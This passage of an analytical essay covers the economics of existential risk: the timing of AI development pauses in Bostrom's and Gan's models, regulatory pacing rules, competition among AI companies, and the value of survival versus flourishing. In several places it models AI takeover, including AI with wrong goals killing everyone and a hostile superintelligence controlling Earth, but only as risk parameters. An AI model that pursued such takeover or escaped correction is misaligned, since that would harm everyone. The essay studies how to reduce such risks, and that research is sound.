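In practice, companies release one model after another, not in the single launch that Binder's rule assumes. A slowdown spreads the same improvements over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses this accounting to question whether slower technological progress is safer. If a dangerous technology already exists, stagnation leaves people exposed to it forever, whereas much earlier work assumed that a world without growth would face no danger. Faster growth may bring protective technologies sooner, and it makes societies richer and so more willing to pay for safety. The paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and may well be high. An earlier draft (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) adds that acceleration typically raises risk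 only if policy fails badly or if acceleration itself contributes directly to the danger.

Suppose half of each stage's hazard in the base case is state risk. If both stages take twice as long while nobody learns anything, the total hazard rises from 0.80 to 1.20, and the chance of surviving both stages falls from 45 to 30 percent.

This is a serious objection to slowing all technology equally, since safety research would slow down too, but a much weaker one to slowing AI capabilities while safety research continues. To bring the chance of survival back to 45 percent, researchers would need only about 0.6 of a unit of early work that protects against both risks, which would take three and a half months at two units a year.

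Step risk may also depend on speed. In a passage quoted by 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, faster growth makes the steps themselves riskier. The safest pace is then finite, though still above zero as long as there is any state risk. The hazard seems quite likely to rise this way for AI, because a company that trains three generations of models in a year has little time to study each one before starting the next.

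### A fast approach and a short pause

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers when a pause in AI development is most useful. Bostrom's answer depends on how quickly AI becomes safer at different times. He assumes moderate progress on safety before AGI exists, because researchers can study only its predecessors and have to guess which methods will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for the ways it fails and perhaps use it to help with safety work.

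As in Bostrom's testing scenarios, safety progress is rapid just after AGI becomes available and slows once the easy problems are solved, so a month of work is worth most at the start. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause then for a few months or years before launching. Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": if the planner can also choose how fast to reach AGI, it is often best to get there sooner, because the most productive period then starts earlier.

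Like the testing model, these results count only the interests of people who are alive now, about 2.5 percent of whom die in each year of waiting. That death rate has the same role as the background hazard in Binder's rule. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, a 50 percent launch risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of 9.4 years, until the risk is 19 percent. This result almost exactly matches the 2.5 percent row of the table. If the only alternative were never launching, launching now would be justified in his model at any risk below 97 percent, because success would make people's lives so much longer.

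If future generations count as well, ordinary deaths no longer dominate the calculation, because humanity continues despite them. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that everyone dies before the launch. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait rises from 9 years to 38. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be best on this view, at least in theory. He leaves a full analysis for later.

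Someone whose aim is to prevent extinction should therefore not copy the length of his pauses. His choice of when to pause is easier to defend, because researchers learn from a finished system at the same rate no matter whose interests count. But his advice to hurry towards AGI is weaker for this person, because much of the reason for hurrying is that people are dying now, and a slower approach would also give researchers time to make moderate progress before AGI arrives.

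The main model has no first stage either, since nothing in it can destroy the world before the launch, and until then people die only from ordinary causes. Bostrom does consider whether nearly finished AGI could make the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading the ability to make biological weapons. When he doubles the death rate from the moment AGI becomes available, the best pauses become somewhat shorter.

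### A pause at the start

Gan reaches a different answer with the takeoff model from earlier sections, in which catastrophe can happen at any time during the 18 months and the risk at full speed is 75 percent. A company puts the usual 5 percent of its computing power into safety research, 50 percent into capability research and 45 percent into serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

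Now suppose the company stops capability research for the first 12 months and uses that computing power for safety research. Safety research then has 11 times as much computing power as before, but because returns diminish, the company learns only 2.16 times as fast. It then develops its models at the original pace, a year late. The risk of catastrophe falls to 15 percent, and starting the pause later would not reduce it further.

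What a short extra pause is worth, per month, depends on three quantities. In Gan's notation it is

v = mA − w,

where m is the knowledge that researchers gain in a month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model in use for another month. At the start, m is 0.186, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month of pause removes about 0.255 of hazard. As the takeoff goes on, A shrinks because much of the danger has already passed, and w grows because the models are stronger. By month 16.7 the value has fallen to zero, and a pause that begins later makes things worse.

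The effect of a pause depends heavily on what the company does during it. The table shows the results for a 12-month pause at the start. The author calculated the first row from Gan's formulas.

| Use of computing power during the pause | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | 40% |
| Safety research also gets the capability researchers' half | 15% |

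Even in the first row the company learns something from watching its models in use, at half the normal rate.

The same formulas apply to the choice between pausing before the first stage and pausing in the interval between stages. In the earlier split of Gan's takeoff into two stages, the second begins at about month 15. A 12-month pause at that point, with the freed computing power going to safety, would leave a 51 percent risk of catastrophe. It would come too late to reduce the first-stage danger, and the company would spend the year running a much stronger model. Slightly more than half of the extra hazard, compared with the earlier pause, comes from the delay and the rest from the year of exposure. Even if research in the interval immediately removed all the remaining danger, the total risk would be 29 percent, which is the risk of the first stage.

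Research may be more productive during a later pause, and its results may stay useful for longer. Gan also gives an exact condition for preferring the later pause: the extra protection after the later date must be greater than the protection the earlier pause would have given in the meantime, plus any increase in the danger of the pause itself. The condition works out as follows in four versions of the scenario.

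| Productivity of safety research during the takeoff | Knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to pause is clearly better than pausing at the start only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge fades, and even then the gain is just three percentage points. A planner who doesn't know which row applies therefore loses little by pausing at the start.

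The company can get some of the benefit without slowing development. In the paper on allocating computing power, Gan lets the company take computing power for safety from its customers while capability research continues at full speed. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months of average service. If the company does most of this safety work early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point for the same loss of services.

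Early safety work is better because it protects against more of the danger ahead, and because customers lose less while the models are still weak. As an earlier section described, a regulator would lose little by fixing the shares of effort in advance, unless safety work speeds up capabilities. So a government that can't stop development could still ask for something useful. But a 51 percent risk is terrible, and a year's pause lowers the risk far more.

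Both are working papers dated November 2026 that no journal has reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulations, then checked the output. The numbers still rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, including the assumed fall from 75 to 40 percent that sets the productivity of safety research. Given that assumption, it isn't surprising that a pause with more than twice as much learning lowers the risk further. If safety research were half as productive, the same pause would leave a risk of about 38 percent.

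The order of the results is more reliable than their size. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent instead of 75, pausing at the start would leave a risk of about 3 percent, and the case for an early start would be the same.

### Why Bostrom and Gan place the pause differently

Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up sharply when AGI arrives, while in Gan's main scenario its productivity stays constant. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because tripling productivity alone doesn't change Gan's best date.

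The more important difference is whether the pause itself is dangerous. In Bostrom's model, AGI is harmless until someone launches it, so developers can study it for a year with no risk except from ordinary causes of death. In Gan's, the company keeps using its latest model during the pause, which by month 15 carries a risk of about 5 percent a month at first. A company could reduce this risk by locking the new model away and letting customers use an older one. If that worked perfectly, the pause at month 15 would leave a 37 percent risk instead of 51 percent.

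That is still much worse than 15 percent, because Gan's world has already faced a 29 percent risk in the first stage by then, whereas Bostrom's has faced none. If the first stage were harmless too, and researchers could safely contain the stronger AI model, the two dates would be equally good in Gan's model. Any increase in productivity would then make the later date better.

A planner can therefore decide when to delay by asking how large the first risk is and whether early research would reduce it. If the first risk is losing control of human-level systems, it is probably the same kind of problem as the second, and the delay should come early. If the first risk is misuse, a year of alignment research won't reduce it much, and Gan's main reason for starting early no longer applies. A delay between the two risks is then worth more, as long as developers can keep the dangerous system out of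 use.

The base case is less favourable to an early pause than Gan's scenario, because its first risk is only 10 percent. Even so, saving all the delay for the interval is risky. Developers may not recognise when the first stage ends, and on the fastest forecasts they would have only a few months to agree to stop. A planner who can split the year of delay might use most of it early and keep a few months for studying the system just before its launch. Gan compares pauses of a fixed length and doesn't test such a split when both productivity and the loss of knowledge are uncertain.

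### What governments could require

The AI Futures Project has proposed four ways of pacing a leading company. The first is a temporary pause on improving capabilities, during which all computing power serves customers. The second is a set of minimum shares, such as 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves very little for improving capabilities. The third is a requirement that companies do their AI research with older models, such as ones nine months behind the best. The fourth is a ceiling on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, judged by outside assessors.

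Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a similar case in September 2026. As Gan describes it, he argues that slowing capabilities could give researchers another year or two to work on alignment, test models and understand what happens inside them. He also thinks today's models have made safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. This supports a pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety, which leaves a 15 percent risk in Gan's scenario, over the AI Futures Project's version, in which it all goes to customers.

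Gan tested rules of these kinds in ten versions of the safety technology, for example with research that becomes more productive as AI improves.

| Rule | Effect on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Pause, with freed computing power going to safety | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
| Older models for AI research | Between a 12-point rise and a 36-point fall |
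| Monthly ceiling on risk | Between a 24-point rise and a 74-point fall |

Rules that put computing power into safety early help in every version. Requiring older models for research is less reliable because most of the delay it causes comes late in the takeoff, when the models in use are already dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, this requirement would raise the risk of catastrophe by 17 points, and the minimum shares would raise it by 5.

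Even a pause near the start would lower the risk by almost 5 points. Computing power keeps growing while the company waits, so the company later spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels. But this benefit exists only if moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it does, catching up after the pause could raise the risk. Many people worry about a pause for this reason, and they call the unused computing power an overhang.

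A monthly ceiling limits the danger in each month directly, but it only loosely limits the total. Gan's scenario uses a ceiling of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. If all three stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly worse than with no restrictions. Plans that keep within the ceiling do much better in practice because their monthly risk is usually well below it.

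In the safest plan Gan describes, the company puts all its computing power into safety for a year and then follows the original path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total and the rest goes to safety. The risk falls to 2 percent, but customers get nothing for 30 months. A company probably couldn't survive that without public money.

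A ceiling also limits when a pause can start. At full speed, the hazard passes Gan's ceiling just after month 13, about two months before the second stage begins, so a regulator who has promised to stay under the ceiling can't save the delay for the interval. An early 12-month pause wouldn't be enough on its own either if the company then went back to its usual 5 percent for safety. The pause would have to last more than 17 months, which is longer than the rival allows.

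### Whether one company can slow down alone

The discussion so far has assumed that one decision maker controls the pace. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three companies that each choose how much computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe would destroy all of them, but only one can win the commercial lead. When they choose separately, they get through the takeoff in 18 months, with the same 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If they were bound by the common rule that best served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the risk would be about 4 percent.

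When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit. Each company can still improve its own chance of winning by speeding up, while most of the added danger falls on the others. The direction of this effect is easy to believe, but its size is partly an assumption, because Gan fitted the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose to race at the speed they do.

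Safety rules would not solve the problem either if companies could still develop AI at any pace. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan finds that requiring every company to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety would lower the risk only from 75 to 54 percent if they kept racing.

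A company that is ahead may still do some good by slowing down on its own. Bostrom thinks this is one of the more attractive kinds of pause, because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. That rival might also stop for a while if the danger is clear enough. But he thinks the current lead is only a few months, and it is not clear who has it. That could be enough time for a short test before a launch, but hardly enough for the year that Gan's early pause requires.

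Governments can impose longer pauses, but these can go wrong in more ways. A ban with an exemption for national security might move the work into military programmes, where fewer people can see it. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to stop when it matters. This is the best argument against Gan's timing, because the first months of the takeoff are also when the danger is hardest to see. Gan's model does not include voters or the possibility that people lose patience.

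An agreement between countries would remove some of the pressure, since the leader can delay for only about a year because of its rival. Semafor reports that the group behind the four options has also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which calls on the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. If both stopped, the leader would no longer have to choose between using its year early and using it late. But each would have to trust the other to keep to the pause, and Bostrom warns that a country might continue in secret, or start a conflict by accusing the other of doing so. He suggests a more modest agreement for two closely matched countries, in which both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

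## Count the risks and the value that lie beyond the second stage

So far, a world that gets through both stages has counted as saved, whatever happens afterwards. But it may still face wars, engineered pandemics and dangers nobody has thought of yet, and even if it survives them all, it may turn out badly.

Let V be the expected value of everything after the second stage, given that the world gets there. The expected value of the future is then

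s1 × s2 × V.

V multiplies the gain from work on either stage, so it cancels when a funder compares the two. If a third risk of 40 percent follows the two in the base case, the chance of surviving everything falls from 45 to 27 percent. Removing the first risk then adds 3 percentage points instead of 5, and removing the second adds 27 instead of 45, so the gain from removing the second is still nine times as large.

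A funder who is only dividing money between the two stages can therefore often ignore what comes later. But V matters if the funder is also considering other causes, or if their work on one stage would change V.

### What a saved century is worth

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Let W be the value of the future at the start of a century. With probability 1 − r, humanity survives the century, gains v and then faces the same prospects again. So

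W = (1 − r)(v + W), which gives W = v(1 − r) / r.

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent a century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent.

Suppose somebody removes this century's risk but can't change the risks in later centuries. The future is then worth v + W, or v / r, and the gain is v, whatever the risk was. For example, removing a 20 percent risk adds a 20 percent chance of a future worth five centuries, counting the present one, which is a gain of one century. Removing a 2 percent risk gains the same amount, because it adds a 2 percent chance of a future worth 50 centuries.

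When risk is high, removing a given fraction of this century's risk prevents more of it, but the world is also less likely to last afterward. In this model the two effects cancel. But taking one percentage point off this century's risk is worth less when risk is high. It is worth half a century if the risk in every century is 2 percent, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20 percent.

Thorstad concludes that a high estimate of the risk doesn't by itself make reducing it more important than other good causes. An action that lowered this century's risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century's value, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

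Even under more optimistic assumptions, reducing risk gains little when the risk is high. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth almost 50,000 times the value of the present century when the risk is 0.2 percent, but only 4.5 times when it is 20 percent. If every century has the same value, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century gains only five ninths of a century's value when the risk starts at 20 percent.

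### If the danger passes

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay high. On this view, humanity is living through a *time of perils*, a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, and will be much safer if it survives it. The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20 percent a century during the dangerous period and falls afterwards.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
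|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 |

(Thorstad's text gives 0.1 percent as the later risk for the figure of 160, but the formula and the paper's own table give 0.01 percent.)

The work is therefore very valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad doubts that both are true. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful.

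One hope is that humanity will become wiser, for example if the largest countries learned to care about everybody instead of only their own citizens. Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall by much more than such a change could achieve. Each of these countries has at least 5 percent of the world's population, so reducing the risk would become at most 20 times as important to them.

Another hope is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as in Leopold Aschenbrenner's early version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. Thorstad says this is probably the best argument, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most of the worry is about technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each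 country would prefer to let the others pay.

Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but natural risks are a tiny part of the 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe that Ord estimates for this century. A few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to stop a hostile superintelligence that already controlled Earth.

AI itself may end the dangerous period. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote and sets it aside, but it is the most relevant one for the two AI risks. If people get through the second stage with a superintelligence they can trust, it might prevent later catastrophes, and the dangerous period might last only a few years. This is the best argument for expecting a short period of danger followed by great safety, though it depends on a system that nobody has built.

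In the base case, a later risk of 0.01 percent a century would make V worth 9,999 centuries. Removing the first AI risk would then gain about 500 centuries, and removing the second about 4,500. If the later risk were 20 percent a century, V would be worth four centuries, and the gains would be 0.2 and 1.8 centuries. Removing the second AI risk gains nine times as much as removing the first in both cases, but a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets has to know which future is more likely.

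### Further hurdles

The danger may also return. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lets the risk and the value differ from year to year. If r_t is the risk in year t and v_t the value of that year, the expected value of the world is

(1 − r_1) × v_1 + (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2) × v_2 + (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2)(1 − r_3) × v_3 + …

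A project's value is how much it changes this sum. In one example, the risk is about 20 percent over the next century and 0.01 percent a year after that, and the calculation stops after 10,000 years. The world is then worth about 5,117 years like the present one. Halving the risk for the next five years adds 28.6 years, nearly all of them after the dangerous century, because people must survive those five years to reach the long period after it.

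The same formula can describe a series of dangerous periods, which Muñoz Morán calls great filters. Each is followed by a safer period, which people reach only if they have survived everything before it. The time of perils is the special case with only one dangerous period.

With the report's default numbers, adding a second hurdle lowers the value of reducing risk now by only about a fifth, according to its main table (the text says about a quarter). Preparing for the first hurdle is still useful if humanity will probably survive the second.

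The effect reverses if the work's benefits last long enough to help at both hurdles. A project that lowers the risk for 2,000 years is worth about 22 percent more with two hurdles than with one, because it also protects people at the second. Muñoz Morán doubts that many projects will have effects lasting more than 50 years. The AI risks are only 18 months apart, so a project's effects would not have to last nearly that long, but the project would have to work on much stronger systems.

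A safe period may also last longer than in these examples. If the risk stayed at 0.01 percent a year forever, the chance of surviving for a million years would be around 1 in 10^43. If someone thinks a civilisation that has lasted a million years could well last another million, they must expect the yearly risk to keep falling.

Averaging the possible risks before calculating the value is also a mistake. Suppose the later risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent a century. The future is then worth either 99 or 9,999 centuries, an average of 5,049. Putting the average risk of 0.505 percent into Thorstad's formula gives only 197. Even a modest chance that the future is very safe can account for most of its expected value.

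### When the later value doesn't cancel

V no longer cancels if work on one stage changes it. Suppose governments prevent all misuse of AI with a worldwide surveillance system, which then helps whoever runs it stay in power for centuries. In the base case, removing the first risk raises the overall chance of survival from 45 to 50 percent. If the surveillance made the future 10 percent less valuable, the whole benefit would disappear.

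Removing the second risk doubles overall survival, so it would still be worthwhile unless it made the future less than half as good. People working on the smaller risk therefore have to be more careful about what their solutions leave behind. (Work on the first stage can also make the second more dangerous, but that changes s2 and not V.)

The two failures may also destroy different amounts of value. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) argues that if a pandemic killed every human but spared other animals, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation during the hundreds of millions of years that Earth remains habitable. An AI that took over and spread through space would probably leave no such opportunity. If we expected a successor civilisation to recover half the value lost in a pandemic, preventing the pandemic would be worth half as much. This lowers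 the value of work on the first stage if the main danger there is an engineered disease.

The interval between the stages has some value, which makes removing the first risk slightly more important. If the interval lasts 18 months and the future after the second stage is worth only 50 years, removing the first risk gains 2.65 years and removing the second gains 22.5. The second risk is then 8.5 times as important as the first, instead of nine times. Only someone who expects a long interval and a very short future needs to allow for this.

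### Surviving and flourishing

A world that survives may achieve only a small part of what it could, which Forethought treats as a second problem after survival. Let S be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, and let F be how good the future will be if people survive, as a share of the best they could realistically achieve. The expected value is then S × F. The formula omits later risks because Forethought assumes that nobody can change them and that they are the same for every project, so they cancel like V.

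In Forethought's example, S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent, so the future is worth 8 percent of the best one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72. The second gain is 36 times as large, which is again the ratio of the odds, 9 to 1 against 1 to 4. Each percentage point added to F is worth eight times as much as a point added to S.

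The factor of 36 depends heavily on the estimates of S and F. If S is 65 percent and F is 50 percent, poor futures are only 1.9 times as large a problem as extinction. If S is 99 percent and F is 1 percent, they are 9,801 times as large. Forethought favours a figure of around 100. Someone who believes most surviving futures will be good has much less reason to work on improving them.

Forethought adds that worlds saved from catastrophe may be worse than average. Suppose half of all worlds are well run, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and 19 percent of the best value if they survive. The other half are badly run, with a 38 percent risk and 1 percent of the best value. The two kinds of world still average an 80 percent chance of survival and 10 percent of the best value if they survive. But a world that would have perished without help is 95 percent likely to be badly run, so its expected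 value if saved is only 1.9 percent. In this example, improving surviving futures is about 185 times as large a problem as preventing catastrophe.

The worlds that people save from takeover may instead be unusually valuable. If clever software can do far more with existing chips than people realise, takeover is more likely, but the best possible future is also better. Forethought considers this argument weaker but says the question is debatable.

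Adding F to the base case gives a future worth 4.5 percent of the best one. Making surviving futures as good as possible would then be worth nine times as much as removing the second AI risk and 81 times as much as removing the first.

### Why the larger problem may not deserve most of the money

Forethought compares the two problems by how large, neglected and tractable they are, and doesn't conclude that funders should abandon work on survival.

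It guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival. As AI and engineered diseases become more frightening, people will spend more on staying alive. The US government usually values a life at $10 million, which implies that Americans should be willing to pay over a trillion dollars to remove a 0.1 percent chance that they all die. Hardly anyone cares as much about whether distant galaxies are put to good use.

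But it also guesses that the work is 10 to 100 times less tractable. A company can pay for alignment research by itself, but establishing rights for AI systems or rules for settling space requires laws and often treaties. People may oppose changes that leave them worse off now. Some of the questions will arise only after a superintelligence exists, when early work may be out of date and AI will be able to do most of the thinking. There may also be too little time left to build a new field.

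Forethought replies that work on AI takeover looked just as hopeless when almost nobody was doing it. Researchers made progress by studying early versions of the problem in weaker systems. They could do the same here by working on which values today's AI should have, or on who may mine an asteroid.

Forethought concludes that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel, and that flourishing is at least comparable to survival in priority. This conclusion is more cautious than its numbers imply. If neglectedness and tractability cancelled exactly, a problem 36 times as large would deserve 36 times the priority. That multiple would be 3.6 at the least favourable ends of the guesses and 360 at the most favourable.

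The numbers fit the conclusion better if each unit of work removes the same fraction of what remains, as in the curve used for the AI risks. Neglectedness then doesn't count separately, and flourishing has between 0.36 and 3.6 times the priority of survival, which is a good reason to support some of both. But nobody has measured how tractable either kind of work is.

### If survival is unlikely

The formula S × F still applies if the chance of survival is only 1 percent. A project that made surviving futures 100 times better would then do as much good as one that made survival certain. But improving those futures becomes a different kind of work, because the benefits appear only in worlds that survive, and those may be very strange.

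If most worlds survive, a funder can plan for a future much like the one people expect. If almost none do, something unusual probably saved the few that did. Terrorists may have destroyed the data centres, a dictator may have seized control of AI, or civilisation may have collapsed before anyone built a superintelligence. Ordinary forecasts about politics and the economy are poor guides to those worlds.

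Assuming that the world survives may even change someone's moral beliefs. Someone might suspect that human minds are special, which would make it less likely both that machines can match them and that animals matter as much as people. Survival is more likely if machines can't match human minds, so a person who assumes survival should be less confident that animals matter as much as people. In one worked example, that confidence falls from 59 to 34 percent.

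Surviving worlds may also differ so much that the same project helps in some and does harm in others. Shifting power from AI companies to governments would be good if humanity survived because governments were unusually sensible, but bad if it survived because governments started a nuclear war that stopped AI research. Whatever saved the world may also undo earlier work. For example, a carefully drafted law won't matter much after a coup.

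This objection is weaker if survival depends on a single piece of luck. One company's training run might happen to produce a trustworthy system, and the rest of the world could then be ordinary. The objection is also weaker in the base case, where 45 percent of worlds survive and needn't be strange.

Work on flourishing can still matter in the worlds that survive, but if it had any effect in only one in ten of them, its value would fall from nine times that of removing the second risk to slightly less than that of removing it. Work on survival has an advantage here because the worlds it rescues are often ordinary ones, which people know more about how to plan for. Someone who is pessimistic about AI should therefore ask how well any project to improve the future would work after the event that made survival possible.

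### How much a society should pay

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates what a society should give up to avoid two successive AI risks. In its example, AI takes over running the economy. There is a 10 percent chance that the AI kills everyone immediately because it has the wrong goals. If it doesn't, there is a 10 percent chance that it kills everyone 50 years later because its goals have gone wrong and nobody can correct them.

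By one estimate, society should be willing to give up 93.9 percent of its consumption every year, forever, to remove both risks. If there were only a 10 percent immediate risk and no later one, removing it would justify giving up 87.5 percent.

The planner in this model considers every halving of consumption equally bad, whether people are rich or poor. With the assumptions behind these figures, certain and immediate extinction is as bad as halving consumption about 30 times. A 10 percent chance of it is therefore as bad as three halvings, which leave 12.5 percent of consumption. The later risk adds the equivalent of about one more halving, which leaves roughly 6 percent.

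About half of those 30 halvings come from growth. In the model, if AI goes well, consumption grows by 30 percent a year forever, and extinction would destroy all of it. The rest come from how good life already is. The results imply that today's consumption is around 47,000 times the level at which life has no value in the model, though this number isn't in the paper.

The table shows how the answer depends on these assumptions. The last three rows are the author's calculations from the same formulas.

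| Change to the example | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| None | 93.9% |
| Consumption grows by 5% a year instead of 30% | 79% |
| Planner discounts the future by 5% a year instead of 3% | 85% |
| Planner discounts the future by 1% a year | 99.9% |
| Both risks are 1% instead of 10% | 25% |
| Consumption grows by 2% a year | 75% |
| Consumption grows by 2% a year, and is now 100 times the zero-value level | 48% |
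| Later risk comes after 18 months instead of 50 years | 98% |

A constant risk from other causes has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If something else has a 2 percent chance of ending humanity each year, the answer is the 85 percent in the third row.

Giving up 93.9 percent also sounds more extreme than it is, because it is a share of an economy that doubles every 2.3 years. People would start with about 6 percent of today's consumption, return to today's level in a little over nine years, and then become far richer. At an ordinary growth rate, giving up the same share would leave them poor for more than a century.

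Growiec and Prettner consider their choice of preferences cautious, since most estimates suggest people care even less about becoming very rich. With those preferences, society should give up almost everything to remove the risk, or refuse to build the AI unless it is almost completely safe.

Their result is the most that society should pay for complete safety, and it doesn't measure how much safety a given sum would buy. A research programme that cut the immediate risk only from 10 to 9 percent would be worth about 19 percent of consumption.
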